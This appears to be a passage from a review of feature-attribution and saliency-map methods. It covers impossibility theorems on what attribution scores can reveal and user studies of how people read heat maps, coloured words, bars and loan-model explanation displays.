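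Deleting a highlighted word may not change the model's output if another word is redundant with it. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, one for "great" and one for "excellent", and both are 1 in a particular review. With a baseline of 0 for each, the Shapley calculation divides the output of 1 equally, so each word gets ½ and both look important. But deleting either word alone leaves the output at 1.

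Direction is a harder problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods, scores alone cannot reliably tell a reader how the output responds to a feature. The theorem covers methods with two properties. A *complete* method has scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

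$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be a single point or a set of examples. A method is *linear* if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature's function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

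A model with one feature shows the difficulty. The baseline is 0 and the feature's actual value is 2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Score of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B, which rises and then falls | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C, which rises and then falls | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When a model has only one feature, a complete method must assign that feature the whole difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0. The feature therefore scores 1 in both model A and model B, although raising it raises A's output and lowers B's. In model C the feature scores 0, so a map would leave it white, even though C's output changes more steeply near the feature's actual value than A's or B's.

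The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a reader wants to know which of two things happens when feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The reader may use any rule that turns the scores into an answer. Call the rule's specificity its chance of being right for the rising model on which it does worst, and its sensitivity its chance of being right for the falling model on which it does worst. Then

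$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves ½ and ½, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 and 0. For any rule, the two numbers add up to at most 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than a coin toss.

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires a baseline that includes values of the feature outside the range the reader is asking about, as a black image normally does. The set of models must also include ones that behave in any chosen way near the actual input and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition. The proof works by bending the model between the actual input and the baseline until the score takes any desired value, which is how B ends up with A's score. Linear models can't bend, and their scores do reveal how the output responds.

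A guarantee has to hold even for the worst model, but scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages over a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$. For example, with $n = 2$, $a = 1$, an actual value of 1, and a baseline that is equally often −0.8 and 0.8, the output is 0 and the baseline average is 0.64. The score is therefore −0.64, even though the slope at 1 is +1, meaning that increasing the feature raises the output. If $a$ instead follows a standard normal distribution and the other values stay the same, the score has the wrong sign for about 31% of the models.

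They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per data set, they tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. The image result is less relevant to saliency maps because each feature was a single pixel, and readers usually ask about regions.

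A 2021 study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite the study as an example of an inference that, by their theorem, isn't justified without further assumptions. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, which is reliable but can be slow. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, detecting a small effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms takes about 20,000 runs, even assuming the output can't change too steeply.

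The theorem is good evidence that the scores themselves are incomplete, so even a reader who sees every score exactly can't recover the missing information, whatever the colour scale. But the result applies to one kind of question and one family of methods. RISE maps record what happens when parts of the image are dimmed, so they support conclusions about dimming much more directly. The theorem also doesn't cover readers who have other information about the model. A later result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns a different limit, on how faithfully and stably any method can rank strongly correlated features.

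### When the location was not enough

People have read saliency maps badly even when the question was about location. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, a way to measure how much a concept that people can name, such as "striped", affects a network. To compare this method with saliency maps, the team trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. In some training sets the word always named the object, and in others it was often or always random. The team then tested the networks on pictures without the word. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture rather than the word.

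Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw saliency maps, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, for one of two networks. In each of six tasks, they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and said how confident they were. They correctly judged which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. For cabs, both networks had relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw one network's maps thought the caption mattered more, and people who saw the other's saw no clear difference. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

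This result is ambiguous evidence that marks don't convey meaning. The caption and the object were in different places, so a map could in principle have shown the answer without conveying the model's reasons. The scores may have been wrong, or readers may have had no way to weigh a small patch of strong colour on the caption against weaker colour spread over a cab. The study did not separate these possibilities. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not, which suggests that the maps themselves were at least part of the problem.

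In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) come closer to isolating the missing reasons. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven more images without seeing any explanation. While studying, some saw only the images and answers. Others also saw maps from one of six attribution methods, or a control map that marked eye-catching areas without using the model.

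In one task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a network separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't distinguish by shape. The last task used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. The table gives each group's simulation accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

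| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Covering parts of the image | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of the model's answers on the husky-and-wolf images, while people who had seen no map predicted 63%. No method helped people predict the model's answers on the fox images.

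Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show where to look but not what to look for. If a network relies on the background, colour on the snow reveals the rule. But both kinds of fox have ears, and colour on the ears doesn't reveal whether the network responds to their width, shape or fur. To test this, the team measured computationally how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped. Differences in the maps' faithfulness or complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

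The idea is plausible, but the correlation rests on three tasks. The six methods within a task shared the same images and network, so they are not independent tests. The fox task also differed from the others in ways besides similarity. ResNet-50 had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and its confusions between two kinds of fox may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

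A more tightly controlled experiment by Baer and colleagues supports the same distinction, since most readers who saw fully correct maps still could not name the rule.

### Inferring what the explanation never stated

Readers may also fail to notice that anything is missing. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom. The supposed system predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, including glucose and body mass index. It was a logistic regression for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99. Both models are simple enough for the team to know that the explanations were correct, so any mistakes participants made could not be due to scores that misrepresented the model.

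Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: bars showing feature importance, the model's own structure, a chart of how the prediction changed as two features varied, and a statement of the smallest change that would give a better result. After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the information needed to judge only one of them. For example, the feature-importance bars showed that glucose mattered most. They didn't show whether increasing insulin would raise the predicted risk, because for the logistic regression the team had used the absolute size of each coefficient and discarded its sign.

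People understood feature importance and the two-feature chart best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions most readily from these two explanations. Those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. An easy-to-read explanation may therefore give readers less reason to ask what it omits.

The bars described the whole model rather than one decision, and nobody saw a saliency map, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to saliency maps. The gap itself does carry over, because readers can just as easily assume a sign when an image map discards it.

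### Whether a short statement would solve the problem

A caption could tell readers what the marks mean. Under a SHAP map, it could explain that the colours show how the difference between this output and the average output is divided among the words, and that they don't show what would happen if a word changed. Adding a caption takes very little work and requires no new attribution method.

The evidence on whether describing an explanation helps people interpret it is mixed. Xuan and colleagues gave every participant a short description of each explanation's purpose. The description of the two-feature chart stated that all other features stayed fixed, but people still over-interpreted the chart. Because everyone received a description, the study can't show how much worse they would have done without one. Explaining what a picture shows is also different from warning readers what they can't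 conclude from it, and Xuan and colleagues recommend stating limitations explicitly. They cite earlier work by Bove and others in which adding context to feature importance improved people's sense of having understood. However, Baer and colleagues' participants showed that this sense can be a poor guide to whether people can predict the model.

How much a statement could help depends on what information the highlight leaves out. One sentence is enough to clarify whether a highlight is a summary or evidence, provided the system really works as described. A warning could also stop readers from assuming that a positive score means more of the feature will produce more of the output, but they still wouldn't know what more of the feature does. To find out, they need to run the model on changed inputs. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting readers do this and revise their ideas as contradictions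 appear.

The attribution method never computed what the network responded to in a fox's ears, so no general caption can supply it. Recent work has tried to provide that information by other means. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that computes its answer from learned concepts, such as a wheel or the colour yellow on a school bus, and displays how much each one contributed. Users found its concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods, but this does not yet show that they could predict the model's behaviour better. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) places attribution scores beside if-then rules extracted from the same model, so that users can see at which values a feature matters. Three specialists tried the system and found it useful for identifying influential features. The one with no background in explanation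 methods had more trouble connecting the rules to the scores.

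## Whether drawing the same scores differently changes what readers learn

A better drawing of the same scores should help readers if the current display distorts those scores. It should help much less if readers mostly project their own reasoning onto the model, or if the marks don't show why the marked parts mattered.

A clean test would keep the model and the scores constant, change only how the scores are drawn, and measure what people learn about the model. Three experiments come close, one each on text, images and tables. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how important a word was, judged whether a prediction was correct, or said which features had driven a decision. No participants had to predict the model's output for a new input without an explanation, so the experiments test how people read explanations more directly than they test what people know about the model.

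### Correcting the colours of words

After their studies of randomly coloured words, Schuff and colleagues ran a third study in 2022 that compared three ways of displaying real scores. The scores came from integrated gradients, applied to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. Sixty new people each rated words in 150 English review sentences on the same seven-point scale, which produced 9,000 ratings. Each person saw 50 sentences in the usual shades of red, 50 in corrected shades and 50 with bars, and the team balanced the order of the displays across participants.

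The correction tries to cancel the known distortions in advance. It relies on the statistical model from the first English experiment, which predicts how important a word will seem from its colour, length, sentence and other properties. The procedure works as follows:

1. Predict how important the word will seem in its own sentence, and call the result $p$. Because people differ, the procedure averages the prediction over all 7,500 combinations of the 50 participants and 150 sentences in the first experiment.
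2. Predict how important a word with the same original score would seem in a neutral setting, and call this $p_{\text{ref}}$. To find a neutral setting, the team generated 10,001 random combinations of word and sentence properties, gave each a score of 0.5 and chose the one with the median prediction.
3. Subtract to get the predicted bias, $b = p - p_{\text{ref}}$.
4. If $b$ is positive, make the word's red a little paler. If $b$ is negative, make it a little deeper.
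5. Do the same for the next word. After the last word, start again with a smaller step.

Several rounds are necessary because changing one word's colour also changes how the others rank. The change to a word's score $s$ in round $k$ of $n$ is

$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha\left(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\right)^2 \operatorname{sgn}(b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the first step, and $\operatorname{sgn}(b)$ is 1 if the bias is positive and −1 if it is negative. The step therefore depends on the direction of the bias but not its size.

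Suppose a word has a score of 0.50, the first step is 0.1 and there are 100 rounds. The model predicts an impression of 4.2 for the word and 3.6 for the same score in the neutral setting, so the first round lowers the score to 0.40. If the predicted impression is still too high, the second round subtracts another 0.098. If the prediction is then too low, the third adds 0.096. The step shrinks to 0.025 by round 51 and 0.00001 by the last round, so the colour settles near the shade at which the two predictions agree.

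In one of the team's examples, "many thanks 2scompany ...", the model predicted that people would overrate "thanks" and underrate everything else, especially the dots. After 100 rounds, "thanks" was paler, the rest was redder, and nearly all the predicted bias was gone. The procedure removed all the predicted bias from "Horrible service ." but only 76% from the one-word review "Rubbish". Some bias can remain because the shading can't get paler than white or deeper than full red.

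But these percentages refer to *predicted* bias. They show that the procedure corrects the bias that the statistical model estimates, and new ratings were needed to test whether the model held for other readers and other scores. There was some reason to doubt it, because the model had been fitted to ratings of random scores, and the word in the neutral setting was 24.6 letters long, although the team had excluded words of 20 letters or more before fitting. The correction therefore compared every word with one longer than any in the model's data.

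### Bars instead of colour

The bar display leaves the text uncoloured and draws each word's score as a bar in a separate area. Schuff and colleagues expected this to help in two ways. Long words would get no more space than short ones, and every bar would have a visible minimum and maximum, so readers could judge a word's score without comparing it with its neighbours.

The table shows which factors, besides the score itself, had a statistically significant effect on ratings under each display.

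| Factor | Usual colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Order of presentation | no | no | yes |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentiment | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | no | no |

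Drawing the scores as bars removed the effect of word length, and the estimated curve for it was flat. People probably rated long highlighted words higher because the patch of red was larger. If they had done so because they believed that long words matter more to a model, they should have rated long words higher with bars too.

Schuff and colleagues say the correction countered the upward drift in ratings during the experiment. People had started cautiously in the first study, so the correction could compensate by deepening the colours of early sentences. Ratings of the corrected colours showed no drift, but ratings of the usual colours did not drift significantly in this study either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little drift to remove. Ratings of bars started too high and then fell, but the difference between bars and the usual colours was not significant.

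The correction also introduced new distortions. Word length still affected the ratings, though in a different way, and so did sentence length, sentiment and capital letters, which had no significant effect with the usual colours. The likely cause is overcorrection. In the first experiment, people had given lower ratings to words in long sentences, so the procedure deepened the colours of such words. The new readers showed no measurable tendency to do this, so the deeper colours could make the words seem too important. A correction fitted to one group of readers and one set of scores may be worse than no correction when used with other readers or scores.

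Neither display removed the effect of rank. Even when bars showed the scores on a visible fixed scale, people rated a word lower if other words in the sentence had higher scores, so colour vision can't be the whole explanation. People seem to treat importance as relative, which is sometimes the right way to read a saliency map, as in the soup review.

The displays also changed the general level of the ratings. Bars lowered the perceived importance of words by 0.60 units on the statistical model's latent scale, and corrected colours raised it by 1.11. One step on the seven-point rating scale is about 1.6 units wide here, so bars lowered a word's rating by roughly 0.4 of a step and the correction raised it by 0.7. Someone who switches tools could therefore think that words had become more or less important to a model when only the display had changed.

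The study provides little evidence on whether bars reduce belief projection. The effect of sentiment narrowly missed significance with both the usual colours (p = 0.063) and bars (p = 0.051), so there is no sign that bars made a difference. The team suspects that such beliefs vary between people and that a correction would have to adapt to each reader.

Bars may also be less pleasant to use. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by study type, with help from a language model called XLNet. The system showed how much weight the model's attention mechanism gave to each word, using background colour, the darkness of the text or a bar under the word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of background colour at 2.58 out of 5 on average, and bars at 1.75. On a standard workload questionnaire, bars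 scored 56.5 for effort and 49.4 for frustration, compared with 42.4 and 30.3 for background colour. Abstracts with no marks caused the least frustration.

These are the opinions of five people, and they do not contradict the rating study, since people can read a display accurately without liking it. But with a bar under every word, a long abstract has many more bars than a five-word review. A designer who switches to bars to avoid the word-length effect may find that readers stop looking at them.

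### Three colour scales for images

Labarta and colleagues based their 2025 experiment on their model of understanding, in which the reader perceives, comprehends and then interprets an explanation. Each stage depends on a property of the explanation. Perception depends on *legibility*, which pale yellow on white lacks. Comprehension depends on *readability*, which a decision tree with more than 20 nested branches may lack even when it is clearly visible. Interpretation depends on *interpretability*, which is missing from a statement such as "model output reflects input patterns" because it is easy to read but doesn't explain the cause.

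The team illustrates the stages with a photograph of a tench (a freshwater fish). The reader first notices a red patch in the middle of the map, then uses their knowledge of heat maps to interpret red as important, and finally uses what they know about the subject and the model to decide what the patch implies. The reader's goals direct their attention throughout. If this account of the stages is right, marks that are hard to see should also cause trouble at the later stages, and a colour scale that is easier to read should help at all three.

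In March 2025, 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each looked at 16 images with saliency maps. The maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Each person saw maps from one method in all three colour scales: blue-white-red; Coolwarm, a softer blue-to-red scale; and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies. Participants judged whether the AI's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, effort and efficiency. The researchers treated effort as a measure of perception, confidence as a measure of comprehension, and the judgement as a measure of interpretation.

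People correctly judged whether the AI was right 51.4% of the time, and their average confidence was 73%. If the other averages count "the AI is right" as the positive answer, people accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and about 67% of the wrong ones, so their judgements depended little on whether the AI was right.

Labarta and colleagues report no significant differences in accuracy between the colour scales and conclude that colour shapes how people engage with explanations but not what they achieve. Accuracy was too close to chance to support the claim about what people achieve. If knowing the marked region did not help anyone judge the prediction, accuracy would be about 50% with either scale, even if one scale let twice as many people see the region correctly.

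There was also no sign of a smaller group who could do the task. The standard deviation of accuracy was 10 percentage points, and it would have been about 12 if everyone had guessed on all 16 questions. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, by contrast, the average had hidden such a group.

The question participants were asked may partly explain their near-chance performance. Chen and colleagues showed that an explanation computed from the model can't by itself reveal whether the model's answer is correct, so a test of colour scales needs a question that the map can help to answer. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the display from that of the scores' faithfulness, and that the near-chance results call for better testing.

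The published tests do compare people with and without visual impairments. Seventy-eight participants reported an impairment, most often colour blindness. They were less confident than the other 377 and found the task harder and less efficient, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The size of the gap varied with the colour scale. For efficiency, it was larger with Cividis, which was designed for accessibility, than with blue-white-red. The rank-biserial correlation is 0 if neither group tends to give higher ratings and 1 if everyone in one group gives higher ratings than everyone in the other. It was 0.25 with blue-white-red, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm.

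That would be an important warning to designers if it held up, but the figures should be read cautiously. The team compared the two groups within each colour scale but did not publish a test of whether the gap between them differed across scales. The p-values also do not fit the group sizes reported with them. With 377 and 78 people in every comparison, a larger gap should have a smaller p-value. Yet the confidence gap of 0.30 with blue-white-red has a p-value below 0.0001, while the larger gap of 0.46 with Cividis has one of 0.0016. The Cividis and Coolwarm comparisons probably rest on far fewer answers, and the differences between scales are less certain than they look.

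The experiment does not validate the three-stage model, despite the team's claim that it does, because results at the last stage had no room to change. Its best-supported result is that people can be confident about maps that are not helping them.

General rules about colour may not predict how well people read a map. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes a study in which people had to find the odd plot in a set. They did best with a rainbow scale and worst with an even scale of blues, the reverse of what design guidelines recommend. The paper's explanation is that a rainbow divides smooth data into bands of distinct colours, which people can compare. The best scale for a saliency map may depend on the question the reader is trying to answer, because such bands could help someone notice that two maps differ but could also suggest a boundary between "important" and "unimportant"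 where the scores change gradually.

### Six displays of one loan model

The largest experiment used tables of personal data. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Of these, 438 took part in a comparison of six displays, and each person saw only one. All six explained the same model, which recommended whether to give someone a loan based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The model was biased against women. In a test set, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

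Four of the displays show feature attributions:

- A SHAP waterfall plot stacks red and blue arrows that lead step by step from a base value to the predicted probability.
- A SHAP force plot puts the same red and blue contributions into a single horizontal bar.
- ELI5 prints the contributions in a table with green and red rows.
- LIME draws them as bars that point left or right, and adds a chart of the predicted probabilities and a table of the applicant's details.

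The remaining two provide other kinds of explanation. Ceteris-paribus ("all else being equal") profiles graph, for each feature, how the output would change if only that feature changed. Anchors gives an if-then rule that the model will almost always give the same answer if certain features stay within certain limits.

Kaufman and colleagues gave the displays the same contribution values and the same order of features, so comparing the four attribution displays tests whether drawing the same scores differently matters. Participants went through seven scenarios, including one in which a man and a woman received different decisions despite being identical in every other feature. For each scenario, participants answered whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". Their comprehension score was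 the number of correct answers. They also answered questions about whether the model was biased and whether they trusted it.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

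Kaufman and colleagues emphasise that comprehension scores averaged 38.97 for displays that explicitly state the size and direction of each feature's influence, and 23.46 for displays from which readers have to infer them. The four explicit displays all show attributions and the two implicit ones do not, so the 15.5-point gap combines the effect of the drawing with the effect of giving people different information.

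The questions also favoured the attribution displays. An attribution shows which features pushed the model towards "yes", and the question about this contributed about two-thirds of LIME's score. Ceteris-paribus profiles, as the team points out, are not meant to show a feature's importance. If the team had asked whether working ten more hours a week would get the applicant the loan, people with the profile could have read off the answer, while those with a SHAP plot would have had to guess. The low scores show that people did not learn what the questions tested, though they may have learned something else.

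Average comprehension ranged only from 36.3 to 41.2 across the four attribution displays. Some of that difference probably also comes from the displays containing different information. LIME's display includes a chart of the predicted probabilities, which makes the question about the loan easy, whereas the total in ELI5's table is not a probability. The two SHAP plots give the cleanest comparison because they show the same numbers in the same colours and differ only in layout. Their comprehension scores were one point apart.

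Average trust differed more, at 52.0 for the waterfall plot and 45.8 for the force plot. Each average comes from about 73 people, and the paper's text reports no separate test of this pair, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, two plots can inform people equally well but still give them different opinions of the model.

People had only a limited idea of how well they had understood. Perceived and actual comprehension had a correlation of 0.33, so one accounted for about 11% of the variation in the other. This limits what studies can conclude from people's own impressions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a language model to heat maps, SHAP plots and other displays. Perceived understanding rose with every type of display, most of all in the scenario with an image, and perceived trust rose as well. The text may have taught people something, but these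 ratings can't establish that it did.

When Kaufman and colleagues asked people what had helped them understand the model, 186 mentioned colour and 109 mentioned bars. Only 16 mentioned the base value, the starting point to which SHAP adds the contributions. Fifty-two called it one of the least helpful elements, even though the scores only make sense as differences from it. Some people disliked SHAP's use of red for contributions that favoured a loan.

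### Changing the loan display on purpose

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). The team's explanation is that good displays make the bias visible. In their analysis, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, an extra point of comprehension went with 0.63 fewer points of trust. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no clear relation to trust.

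Such an analysis can't show causation, because someone who distrusts computers may also look harder for bias. The team therefore ran three experiments with new versions of the displays and about 75 people in each group. They report the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

One group saw ordinary ceteris-paribus profiles. The other saw the same graphs but could move the mouse over them to see the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's influence. Comprehension was 0.68 standard deviations higher in the second group, perceived bias was 0.22 higher, and trust was 0.26 lower. This is better evidence for the effect of explicit values than the comparison of six displays, because both groups had the same graphs. In principle, both could estimate a feature's influence from how far its line moved up and down, as a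 tutorial had explained, but the second group could read it directly. Even so, the groups differed in more than how the scores were drawn, since the second group was given the answers to some of the questions.

Two groups saw the same display, which combined elements of LIME, SHAP force plots and other displays that had done well. For one group it explained the biased model, and for the other a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. With the fairer model, perceived bias was 0.33 standard deviations lower and trust was 0.44 higher, while comprehension hardly differed. Since the display was the same, this shows that people responded to what the model did and not only to how the explanation looked. Some still considered the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age.

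The last experiment kept the biased model and changed the display. One version had a simple layout without axes, and a more complicated version let people bring up ceteris-paribus graphs for each feature. In the complicated version, perceived bias was 0.27 standard deviations lower and trust was 0.20 higher, although comprehension was almost the same (a difference of 0.07). The team concludes that a display can increase trust in a biased model without greatly reducing people's understanding of it.

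This result is uncomfortable, especially because the version that made the model look fairer contained more information. The extra graphs may have distracted people from the role of sex, or they may have given people a fuller picture in which sex seemed to matter less, so calling the effect "hiding" is an interpretation.

The effects on trust are less certain than the reported p-values below 0.001 suggest. With 75 people in each group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations could easily arise by chance. The analysis seems to have counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios as separate observations. But someone who trusts the model in one scenario will probably trust it in the next, so seven answers from one person provide less information than answers from seven people. The effect of explicit values on comprehension is large enough to remain convincing despite this problem.

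### Which problems redrawing has solved

Two fixes have good experimental support. Drawing scores as bars stops a word's length from affecting how important it seems, and printing the size and direction of a feature's influence helps people who would otherwise have to work them out from a graph. Both help people read the scores from the display, which is the step where the problem arises according to the display view.

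Readers still judge a word against the other words in the sentence when the same scores are drawn differently. Comprehension has also not differed greatly among displays that present the same attributions clearly. Once people can see the direction and rough size of each score, they seem to learn little more from changes to the layout, although such changes may affect trust.

This is roughly what one would expect if projection or missing meaning caused much of the remaining trouble, but the evidence for that is indirect. The loan study's questions were about the contents of the explanation, and a reader could answer nearly all of them correctly without knowing how the model would treat the next applicant. So some displays may still make a model's general behaviour easier to learn.

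### Scoring phrases instead of words

A designer can also change what receives a score. Most text displays colour single words, although people often read in phrases. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people divide a text into pieces of their choice and computes a Shapley score for each piece. The tool removes random combinations of pieces, collects ten answers from a language model for each shortened text and records how often the model gives the answer being explained.

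Grouping words can reverse their apparent order of importance. Suppose a model's answer of "no" depends on three words. "Raw" and "meat" together contribute 0.6, but neither has any effect without the other, and "only" contributes 0.4. If each word is scored separately, "raw" and "meat" get 0.3 each, so "only" has the strongest colour. If "raw meat" is scored as one unit, it gets 0.6 and has the strongest colour instead. Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values for the same model.

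In the team's example, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who loves steak but refuses to eat raw meat. It correctly answered no. When the tool scored whole sentences, the two that contained these facts scored highest, but a reader couldn't tell which part of each sentence had mattered. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" and recalculated the scores. The phrases with the necessary facts got high scores, and the explanation's fidelity, which the tool measures with deletion and insertion tests, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

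(Fidelity here refers to the scores and has nothing to do with simulation accuracy, which some papers call by the same name. For these tests the tool counts words instead of pieces, since one large piece would otherwise have an unfair advantage.)

Ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning, used the tool to make explanations. Four experts then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the one that best informed them about the model's logic and correctness. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The preference for human-made explanations was strongest, at 75%, for questions that required combining several facts. Newcomers to machine learning rated the tool 6.3 out of 7 for helping them understand the language model but only 3.0 for ease of use.

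Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small, but the larger problem here is that it measured preference, not what readers learned. Someone dividing up a text will separate the phrases they think should matter, and a judge who thinks the same way will find the result sensible. The division therefore matches the reader's expectations before the model has given any answer. The tool displays fidelity partly to guard against this kind of confirmation bias, but a high fidelity score does not show that anyone can predict the model's next answer.

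Work on images has similar difficulties. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) changes which regions of a photograph receive scores. In its user study, participants saw a heat map beside a copy of the photograph with everything outside the marked region masked, and had to name the object. Each person saw five maps from each of four methods, and no method could gain an advantage by revealing more of the picture. This is a fair test of whether people can recognise the object from the marked region, but a faithful map of a network that relied on the background would do badly on it.

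## Whether explanations correct readers' expectations or confirm them

People who understood the biased loan model better also trusted it less. Similarly, in the Rutgers experiments with photographs, maps helped people anticipate more of a network's mistakes in both the 2021 and 2022 studies. If readers compare a map with the one they would have drawn, a strange map should make them suspect that the model is wrong.

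Other studies find that people who see an explanation accept wrong outputs, or become surer of what they already believed. These are different problems, though researchers often call both confirmation bias. Someone who accepts the wrong name for a bird they have never seen has no belief about the bird to confirm, so they are trusting the model. It is confirmation bias when a person who already thinks a balcony adds a lot to a flat's price takes notice only of explanations that agree. An explanation could reduce one of these problems and make the other worse.

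### Wrong answers that looked convincing

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on 950 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, in 19 studies of 50 people each. The four were Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of a picture, so its heat map shows the numbers that determined its answer. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain their answers by matching parts of the picture with patches of photographs from their training data.

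In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The pictures showed either everyday objects or birds from 200 species. Kim and colleagues hid the category names so that participants had to rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

| Explanation and pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
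|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Grad-CAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |

When people saw Grad-CAM maps of bird images, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. The averages suggest nearly the same pattern in Labarta and colleagues' 2025 experiment with three colour scales.

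These figures don't show that the maps caused people to accept the predictions, because neither experiment included a group without maps. Kim and colleagues point out that, with the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. But people who know nothing about a bird and assume that AI systems are usually right would accept most predictions even without maps.

Another task gives a clearer picture of what the maps conveyed. Participants saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own map, and chose the correct one. For the heat maps, they also chose the answer they thought the model had given. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The results for Grad-CAM and birds were as follows:

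| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct answer | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Identified the model's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the model was wrong, the maps helped people work out what it had answered but not what the bird was. The theorem by Chen and colleagues implies that identifying the bird would have required some knowledge of birds.

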